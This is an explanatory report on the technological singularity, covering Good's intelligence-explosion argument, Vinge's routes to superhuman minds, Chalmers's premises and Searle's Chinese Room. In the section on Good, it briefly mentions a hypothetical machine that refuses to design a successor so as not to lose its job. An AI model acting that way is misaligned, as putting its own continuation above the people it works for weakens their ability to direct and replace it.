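# The technological singularity: whether it requires machines that understand, and what losing control of them would mean

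## The singularity idea and the terms needed to discuss it

The technological singularity is the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth of intelligence and leave human ability far behind. Designing machines takes intelligence, so if engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they can, it can design a successor better than anything the engineers could have produced. The successor can do the same, and the process continues as long as each machine improves on the last. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement drives it, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build their more capable successors, whether or not people still take part. The generation time is the time between a system and its improved successor.

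The statistician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965, and the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the name "singularity" for it. The word is older than either man's argument, and people have used it for several different claims.

### What "singularity" means

In *John von Neumann*, a tribute published the year after the computing pioneer's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. His account does not mention thinking machines or say which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited von Neumann with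 the word, but added that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is not well defined, for instance because it grows without bound, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that the technological use of the term draws more on black holes. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, and similarly, nobody living before superhuman intelligence arrives could foresee what comes after.

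Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Proponents of the strong version also claim that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which can be used to predict roughly when a technology such as AI will arrive.

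Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future produced by smarter minds would differ in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is completely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as Deep Blue. The example does not fully support that claim, because a spectator who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

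Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence rises at the speed of electronics until it reaches physical limits.

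Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, all the way to 2099 denies that smarter-than-human minds would make the future unpredictable or push progress off the old curve. An argument for one school may therefore not support another. For example, a long record of steadily improving chips does not show whether machines can take over the designing.

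The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the uses of the word by strength instead. In a loose sense it covers any ever-more-rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers illustrated the strict sense with a machine that needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years. The next runs at double speed and takes one year, the one after that six months. The generation times add up to

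2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

while after *n* generations intelligence stands at 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, which grows without limit. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years, provided that the same gain stayed available at every step. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, kept the word "singularity" for this kind of case, infinite change in finite time, and listed "intelligence explosion" separately as rapid growth far beyond the human level. Both Hutter and Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics probably rule out the infinite version.

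Chalmers took the core sense to be a moderate one, between the loose and strict senses. In this moderate sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a matching explosion in speed, and with no infinity required. The loose sense is so broad that it might include the spread of the railways, and the strict sense requires something that probably cannot happen. From here on, this report therefore uses "singularity" in the moderate sense, to mean runaway growth of machine intelligence by Good's mechanism, after which people can no longer predict or run human affairs as before. This definition excludes a scenario that Eden found people constantly confused with the singularity, in which humans themselves become superintelligent by merging with their technology.

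### What "understanding" means

Good's loop requires machines that design well. It is harder to settle whether they must also understand what they are doing, partly because people use "understand" in at least three senses. The example of a chess program is enough to distinguish them.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher John Searle described how it worked two years later in The New York Review of Books. The machine could examine 200 million positions a second, looking about twelve levels of moves and replies ahead, and in some positions as far as forty moves. A scoring function written by its engineers gave each position at the end of a line a number, which was low if the machine lost a queen and high if it captured one. IBM claimed the function used about 8,000 factors. The program then worked backwards, giving each earlier position a number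 based on the positions it led to, and picked the move with the best result.

Searle thought the computer that played Kasparov plainly did not understand chess. While Kasparov looked at a chessboard and thought about what to do next, the computer shuffled symbols that stood for chess pieces only because the engineers had decided they would. The symbols could have stood for dance steps without making any difference to the machine. Searle asked readers to imagine a man who has never learned chess, alone in a locked room with a rule book. People pass in strings of symbols, and the man looks up which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins games of chess without knowing that he is playing. He lacks conscious understanding, which here means a conscious grasp of what the symbols mean. The example adapts Searle's older Chinese Room argument. The broader conclusion of that argument,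 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

Other philosophers, such as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding a thing means grasping how its parts connect. This grasp lets someone cope with new circumstances or work out what would happen if things were different. This starting point does not mention consciousness. In this spirit, functional understanding means having internal representations that connect facts and let a system handle cases it has not met before.

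Deep Blue gives a mixed result here. It coped well with positions that nobody had ever played, but its engineers had supplied its entire representation of the board. If someone had changed a single rule of chess, the program would have kept playing by the old rules until the engineers rewrote it.

Beckmann and Queloz describe Othello-GPT, a small AI model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It still produced legal moves, even in parts of the game that the researchers had held back from its training, and they could work out the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. Othello-GPT had formed a representation of the board during training, whereas people wrote one into Deep Blue.

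In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) defines functional understanding more loosely, as roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin finds a good deal of it in current models within bounded domains, but none of the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. This looser definition could include a system the philosopher Ned Block once imagined, which imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous memorized table. Such a system would use information appropriately on every task in the table without connecting anything to anything else. It would lack functional understanding but still produce the right outputs, so it helps to have a separate word, capability, for what a system can reliably do, measured by its outputs regardless of its internal workings.

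Finally, by "understanding" people may mean breadth. When they say a chess program "doesn't really understand anything", they often mean that it can do nothing but play chess. General intelligence is ability across many domains, and on some accounts it includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a given goal. Deep Blue had only a narrow form of it, since it could search for winning chess moves but could not evaluate whether winning was a worthwhile goal.

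The standard definition of superintelligence also requires breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the term to an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, and Wikipedia gives the program Fritz as an example. Chalmers defines superintelligence differently, as intelligence at least as far above that of the most intelligent human as that human's is above a mouse's.

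The distinctions between these terms also matter when weighing evidence, because a result that bears on one may not bear on the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats linguistic understanding, world models (internal representations of a situation, like the Othello board) and consciousness separately. It rates the behavioral evidence on linguistic understanding as extensive, the evidence on world models as growing, and the evidence on consciousness as sparse.

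### Why the makers of a trained network cannot read off its reasons

Deep Blue's engineers could in principle explain any move it made, because they had written its scoring function and could trace the numbers back through it. Current AI systems, by contrast, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and passes on the results. Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the values.

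A language model is a network of this kind that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The best pet is a" and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5. If the next word was "dog", the training program computes an error equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69. If the model had given "dog" a probability of 0.9, the error would have been about 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many such adjustments over a very large body of text, the model predicts well, although nobody has decided what any particular weight is for.

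Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell why a system produced a given output. A large written program can be opaque, though someone had a reason for each line. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Joshua Batson, a researcher at the company, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers".

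After training a model to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores what the model does and changes its weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The scores may come from a test with checkable answers or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, from people's preferences between possible replies. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can remove its effects afterwards like a filter.

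An agent is a model inside software that treats some of the model's output as actions, such as querying a database or running a program. The software carries out these actions and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's capability therefore depends on both the model and the surrounding software and tools, which can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

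Many models also work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is another output of the same opaque network and need not match the computation that produced the answer, though readers easily take it for an explanation because it is in ordinary language. Interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself. One of its methods is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to detect, from a network's internal activity, whether the network represents a particular thing. Researchers used probes to recover the Othello board.

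Chalmers based the argument for a singularity on capability alone. He stipulated that behavior is the only measure of intelligence, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This leaves open whether a singularity requires machines that understand what they do, in any of these senses, or only machines that do it well. It also leaves open what it would mean for people to lose control of tools they can no longer follow.

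## What Good and Vinge argued about runaway machine intelligence

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

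The early steps are hard to dispute because they follow from the definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition is much broader than it has to be, since a machine that designed excellent computers and wrote bad poetry could still start the loop.

Good's earlier versions of the argument required less of the machine. Reviewing a book on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), he guessed that a machine would overtake a person intellectually at about the point where it could do its own programming. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that once engineers had a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an explosion would follow. He expected that no mechanical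 brain would be really useful until it neared a "critical size", and that the world would then go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many.

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described how machines might reach that point. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

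Much depends on how little it would cost to go from a machine as intelligent as a man to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied in a 1965 paper that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation, but elsewhere in the paper he explained why he expected the early stages to be the hard ones. A baby's first familiarity with objects and speech sounds seemed to him more remarkable than anything it achieves later, so he thought most of the struggle would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape.

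Good also noticed that a machine able to design its successor might refuse to, like one in a science fiction story that does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition by gradually acquiring new equipment. His answer covers a machine that is unwilling to design a successor, but not one that tries to improve and finds it too hard.

### Whether the improvements continue

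If a machine can design a better one, it follows only that there will be one better machine. For a runaway, the successor must also be better specifically at designing machines, and the gains must not shrink too quickly over many generations. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches two units.

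Diminishing returns need not stop growth. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, pointed out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit even though each term is smaller than the last. But it grows extremely slowly, taking 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. Gains like these would not look like an explosion unless the time between generations shrank very fast.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), suggested why people expect a runaway. They imagine an engineer whose task is to become 1 percent smarter, and they assume it stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Each round then takes less time than the last, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson doubted that the difficulty would stay constant, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early,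 so further schooling eventually adds less. Computers had made engineers more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

People still do the thinking in all of Hanson's examples, so they are good evidence that better tools can fail to accelerate progress while human thought remains a bottleneck, but weaker evidence about a loop that also replaces the human thinker. The philosopher Max More, replying to Vinge in the same collection, challenged the idea of such a loop. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to produce anything smarter. More saw no reason why machines at the same level should do better, since they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018)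 summarizes the objections of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who questioned why anyone should expect a critical threshold near the human level. Good's "critical size" is such a threshold, and he offered little evidence for it.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) goes further with a formal argument that ranks idealized machines by the ordinals they know about. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting beyond the infinite, and any decreasing sequence of them must end after finitely many steps. Suppose one machine designs another, knows the new machine's code, and knows that the new machine's mathematical beliefs are true. The designer can then work out a larger ordinal than any the new machine knows about, so the designer ranks higher. Each generation would therefore be less intelligent than the one before, and the chain would end.

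The argument's weak point is its assumption that the designer has a guarantee about what it builds. People who train neural networks have no such guarantee, and a machine that trained its successor might not either. The argument also does not rule out a runaway started by machines that design together. In its idealized setting, though, a lone machine could start a runaway only by building a successor without that guarantee. This suggests that an intelligence explosion does not require a designer to fully understand its successor, and that such understanding may even rule one out.

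Good had been less certain in 1962 than the word "unquestionably" suggests. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", leaving machines that were fantastically useful for looking things up but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. In a note he added that a brain above a certain size might face insuperable problems of organization, as businesses and countries can. He thought a ceiling unlikely, partly because human brains might have stopped growing for other reasons, such as the risk of making people top-heavy. By "explosive" he meant only far faster than any science had developed before, so his claim did not require infinite growth.

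The 1965 paper drops these reservations without answering them. Similar doubts persist. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists unsupported growth assumptions, shortages of computing power and diminishing returns among the standing criticisms of the intelligence explosion. How quickly returns diminish is an empirical question and cannot be deduced from Good's definition.

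### Why Good thought the machine would need meanings

Good did not mention understanding in the explosion argument, but he discussed it separately and at much greater length. In his 1959 lecture he distinguished understanding from "merely behaving right", and thought that in people the difference was mainly being able to put what they do into words. For example, one of the best breaststroke swimmers at his old school was exceptionally intelligent but could not describe how he swam. Good defined understanding in automata as adequately symbolizing, coding or classifying a class of stimuli. This is close to functional understanding, because it concerns how a machine organizes its experience internally. He treated the importance an automaton gives to understanding, as opposed to reinforcement for correct responses, as another parameter for its designers to set.

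By 1965 Good had an economic reason for wanting a machine to handle meanings. The first ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive, and he argued that working with meanings instead of wordings would reduce storage and processing. His argument started from communications engineering. When a square pulse arrives distorted at the end of a noisy line, the receiving equipment works out which pulse the sender probably intended and produces a clean copy. Good called this regeneration, and thought that listeners do the same at several levels. They hear a stretch of sound, decide which word it was, and mostly forget the sound. People often remember the meaning of a text for years, but seldom its wording. On this account, meaning is the last stage of regeneration, and each stage leaves less to store.

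Good then used a numerical example to show how representing meanings reduces the number of links a brain needs. He supposed that people can express each proposition in 100 ways. If the brain linked wordings directly, associating "the bridge is closed" with "the bus will be late" would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, one for each pair of wordings. N associations between propositions would become 10,000N associations between statements, so a million would become ten billion. A brain that first converts each wording into its meaning needs only the original N links, plus a route from each wording to its meaning.

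The figure of 100 wordings per proposition was a pure guess, as Good admitted. The conclusion does not depend much on it, because the saving grows with the square of the number of wordings, and even ten per proposition would give a hundredfold saving. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that different wordings share nothing in the brain, which Good made only for the sake of argument. "The bridge is closed" and "they have closed the bridge" share most of their words, and a system that used this overlap could achieve part of the saving without representing meanings.

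Good expected this efficiency to matter most for long-term recall, because remembering one fact usually requires having several others in mind. Machines of his day could already store ten million statements, his upper limit on what a person could learn in a lifetime, but finding the right one was harder.

His discussion of word associations seems to offer a better argument. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million possible pairs, and nobody could collect a large enough sample of language to judge them all by counting how often they occur together. But a person who knows that "bus" goes with "fare" will connect "ferry" with "fare" without having seen the two words together, because buses and ferries belong to the same group of things. The simplest learning machines of the time could not do this because they relied on frequencies alone. Cheaper memory would weaken the argument from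 storage, but it would not help a machine judge a pair of words missing from its records.

This left the question of what a meaning physically is. Good considered representing a statement's meaning as the set of all statements equivalent to it, but found this too unwieldy for a machine. Storing one standard version from each set would require a language in which every statement had a single standard form, and designing that language might take an ultraintelligent machine. Behaviorists interpreted the meaning of a statement through the responses it produces. Good thought their approach was useful for educating a machine but insufficient for designing one, because a designer can hardly ignore what happens inside the machine.

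He therefore looked for an internal representation, and adapted a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In this theory a thought corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together, and a train of thought is one assembly following another. Let T be someone's train of thought so far, G their frame of mind, and S a statement they have no reason to doubt. For each assembly A that might come next, Good compared its probability when the person hears S with its probability when the person hears that S is false:

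log [ P(A | T, G, S) / P(A | T, G, not-S) ]

To a first approximation, the meaning of S is the collection of these values for every A, T and G. Suppose someone about to go out hears that it is raining. The probability that they next think of an umbrella might be 0.4, compared with 0.02 if they had heard that it was not raining. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. For the thought of sunglasses, the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.2, which gives about −3. The thought of an unpaid bill is equally likely either way, so its value is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. "It is not raining" has the same values with the signs reversed, as a negation should.

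Good also considered comparing a person's response to hearing S with their response to hearing nothing. But someone already watching the rain through a window may think of an umbrella with probability 0.4 whether or not anyone mentions the weather. The logarithm would then be zero, and an ordinary sentence would have no meaning for that listener. He kept this second quantity as a measure of a statement's "effectiveness" rather than its meaning, which should not depend much on what a person already believes.

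Good's formula has no term for consciousness. He suspected that people had overlooked the economic function of meaning because they associate meaning with the metaphysics of consciousness. Anyone with access to a language model's next-token probabilities can make a roughly parallel calculation by comparing the probabilities after a statement with those after its denial. But A in Good's formula is an event inside the system, so a ratio computed only from outputs would be closer to the behaviorist account that he thought inadequate.

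Designers would not have to calculate any of these values. Good believed that a neural network could learn semantics by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, whereas anyone who built the machine around a standard language would first have to solve every problem of semantics. The designers would need to choose the network's parameters well and connect it properly to its senses and means of acting. An instructor who knew something about semantics would be useful, though not necessarily more so than for a child.

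Good sketched a learning rule in which the strength of each artificial synapse would take one of a fixed set of values. Each time the synapse helped to activate or inhibit an artificial neuron, its strength would have a small probability of moving up a step, and after long disuse a small probability of moving down. Larger probabilities would make the strengths change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

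Engineers now use different rules, and language models learn from predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. But Good was right that a network can acquire useful representations that nobody designed, as Othello-GPT did when it learned to represent the board. He also foresaw that this would make machines harder to understand. In a note to his 1962 essay, he wrote that people would tend to credit a machine with judgment when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

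### Vinge's four routes and machines that wake up

Vinge approached the subject as a novelist who had trouble imagining the future. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes his recollection that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in Omni magazine that once people created intelligences greater than their own, the world would pass beyond human understanding, and he compared the change to the center of a black hole. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

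In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect.

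Only the first of these closely resembles Good's scenario. Vinge called the enhancement of people through computers and networks intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely easier to achieve than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A world of enhanced people could be a singularity in Vinge's sense, though not in the sense used here.

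Vinge also gave a reason for the acceleration, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which works through trials in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations far faster than we do would be ahead of us by a comparable margin, and would use part of their ability to create still more intelligent minds in even less time. The analogy makes a sudden change of pace more plausible, since one has happened before. It applies best to problems that a mind can solve by simulation, and More's point about waiting for experiments applies to the rest.

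Vinge was less clear about what it takes for a machine to "wake up", a phrase he put in quotation marks and never defined. Some of his language suggests consciousness. He wrote of "self-aware machines", and imagined researchers taken by surprise because all their previous models had been "catatonic" and they were only adjusting some parameters. His account of how the singularity might fail suggests a capability instead. In it, hardware stops improving because people cannot automate the complex design work that better hardware needs. They end up with some very powerful machines, but nothing ever wakes up and no runaway follows. Those machines lack the ability to do design work, so "waking up" may only mean that software has acquired it.

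### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a mind of human quality runs faster, from strong superhumanity, in which the quality of thought itself is different. He found the second hard to describe precisely. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. At a millionfold speedup, a figure he used elsewhere in the essay, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand chess. Vinge added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

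The example shows a weakness in any forecast based on hardware alone. Another contributor to the 1998 replies supposed that programmers could already model a small insect's intelligence, and that computers forty years later had a million times the memory and speed. The result would be "a lot of very fast insects", because modelling greater intelligence would require better design methods. Max More made the same point against Vinge. He thought weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, but saw no reason for strong superhumanity to follow automatically from weak.

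The objection is weaker for more capable minds. A fast engineer, unlike a fast dog, could try to improve its own mind, and could do centuries of work in a short time wherever experiments did not slow the work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions two further replies. A machine might use more powerful mental representations than people do, and so surpass them in quality as well as speed. Engineers might also be able to copy a human brain in software, in which case the mind they speed up would be human from the start. Neither reply shows that a faster mind must become a better one, but both suggest that whether speed is enough depends on what the mind can already represent, which is a matter of functional understanding.

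### What each argument commits its author to

Vinge conceded that the runaway might never happen. One possible reason was that Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right in arguing against thinking machines. Another was that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, as some had conjectured, which could leave the hardware of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

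Of the two thinkers Vinge cited, Penrose poses the greater challenge to the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He holds that human minds do something that no computation can reproduce, which could limit what machines can achieve. Searle denies that running a program is enough for conscious understanding, but allows that a program might still give all the right answers. His argument rules out a runaway only if a machine has to be conscious to design a better one, and Vinge never argued that it does.

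In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to the possibility of failure in more practical terms. People might never work out how to "do the software" or, in more mystical terms, "find the soul in the hardware". Larger and larger software projects would then fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster chips would disappear, and manufacturers would slow their improvements despite facing no physical barrier. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. His new definition, which resembles Good's from 1965, requires creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension" and does not mention being awake.

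Good could accept Searle's conclusion without changing his argument, because the explosion follows, if at all, from what the machine can do. His separate claim about meaning concerns the cheapest way to build such a machine, and it refers to internal representations that carry out a function. If engineers found an equally cheap way to build a brilliant designer with no representation of meaning, Good would have been wrong about semantics, but the explosion argument would be unaffected. He left open whether machines could feel anything, and listed the possibility that they might feel pain among the ethical problems of building them. His argument does require that improvements keep coming, an assumption he supported with little more than confidence.

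Unlike Good, Vinge does not need machines to do the designing, since enhanced humans would also qualify, but he does need a superhuman mind of some kind, because he called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Suppose a network of automated laboratories designed ever better machines but was no more aware than a thermostat. Good would count this as an intelligence explosion. In 2007 Vinge could have agreed, if the machines surpassed people at everything, but a reader who takes the word "awake" in his 1993 essay literally would have to call the result a glut.

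## Philosophical arguments over whether the runaway needs understanding

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used three labels. AI means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ means intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++ means superintelligence, which Chalmers measured by the gap between a person and a mouse. The argument runs:

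1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban, or machines that do not want successors.

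Chalmers called the first line the equivalence premise and gave two main arguments for it. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument from evolution also bears on whether a designer has to understand its work, because natural selection produced minds that understand without understanding anything itself, although it took hundreds of millions of years.

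The second line, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce geniuses by improving the process. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. A learning algorithm is more promising, because programmers who reached the human level with one could probably go further by improving the algorithm or extending the training.

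The third line, the amplification premise, is Good's own step. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

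A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley showed why the thesis matters with a parody of Good's argument. If people could train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching, a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers. Few people would expect this explosion, although the argument has the same form as Good's. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. The logical form of Good's argument therefore does not establish its conclusion without further facts about machine design.

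### What a behavioral measure leaves out

None of the premises mentions understanding, because Chalmers stipulates that behavior is the only measure of intelligence. Behavior here includes the outputs a system is disposed to produce as well as those it does produce. Searle and Block hold that a machine could duplicate human behavior and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, and that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same mental life, but the stipulation lets him argue for a singularity without settling that dispute.

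One drawback of the stipulation is that it weakens the conclusion, leaving open whether the machines would think or feel anything. The answer would matter a great deal to someone deciding how to treat them.

A more serious cost is that "intelligence" becomes a name for a bundle of abilities, and nothing guarantees that the bundle stays together. Chalmers dealt with this by restating the argument without the word. Let G be some ability that a system can have more or less of, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that the system could give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying for people if they can create a system with more of it than they have, and if, for any two systems *a* and *b* further down the line, with *a* the better of the two,

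G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people have programming ability 1 and can build a system with ability 1.1. That system can then build one with at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and so on. Ability passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations.

This runaway is in programming only. It spreads to another ability, H, if for any level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. Chalmers thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and suspected that wisdom might correlate less well with intelligence than calculation does. He also proposed a weaker link, in which designers need not have H themselves as long as better designers are better at creating systems that have it. He considered the strength of these correlations an open question.

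In people, understanding is part of the reason related abilities tend to occur together. A mechanic who understands engines can repair an unfamiliar one, explain the fault to its owner and suggest a better design. Someone who measures only behavior cannot assume that a machine with one of these abilities has the others, and has to check each separately.

The stipulation also covers what a system would do in untested situations, while testers see only a sample of its behavior. Two students may give identical answers in an examination, one because she understands the subject and the other because he has memorized past papers, but new questions would reveal the difference. So although Chalmers removed understanding from the definition of intelligence, it remains relevant as evidence, because a system with functional understanding is more likely to do well on the cases that testers missed.

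Chalmers's argument does not depend on the stipulation. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that AI might lack understanding, he replied that one can equate intelligence with understanding and run the same argument. Machines would reach human-level understanding, go beyond it, and create machines that understood still more. This is fairly easy to accept if "understanding" is meant functionally, but if it means conscious understanding, Searle would reject the first premise for any machine whose only qualification was that it ran the right program.

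### The Chinese Room and machines without motives

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) targeted a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story does not say so. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

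Searle replied with the original version of the locked-room example, which uses Chinese writing instead of chess moves. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself as the man in the room, with rules that let him answer questions in Chinese about the restaurant story as well as a native speaker would. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English. Since he has everything that a computer running the Chinese program would have, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

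According to what Searle called the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rules and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what a single symbol meant. A defender can insist that a second system, which does understand, is now running in the same head. Searle thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove. But he offered little against it beyond the strong intuition that nothing in the man understands Chinese, and people who do not share it have no reason to concede.

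The runaway does not depend on who is right. Suppose the questions passed into the room asked for a better computer chip, and the rules were good enough to produce a correct design. The man would have no idea that he was designing anything, but a factory could build the chip, and it would run as fast as one designed by an engineer who understood it. The thought experiment leaves open whether anyone could write such rules, but if someone did, a lack of conscious understanding would not spoil the design.

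Searle thought that machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and held that an artificial one with the same causal powers could think too. He suggested that people readily say a thermostat "perceives" the temperature or an adding machine "knows how" to add because tools are extensions of human purposes, which makes it natural to describe them in terms borrowed from their users' minds.

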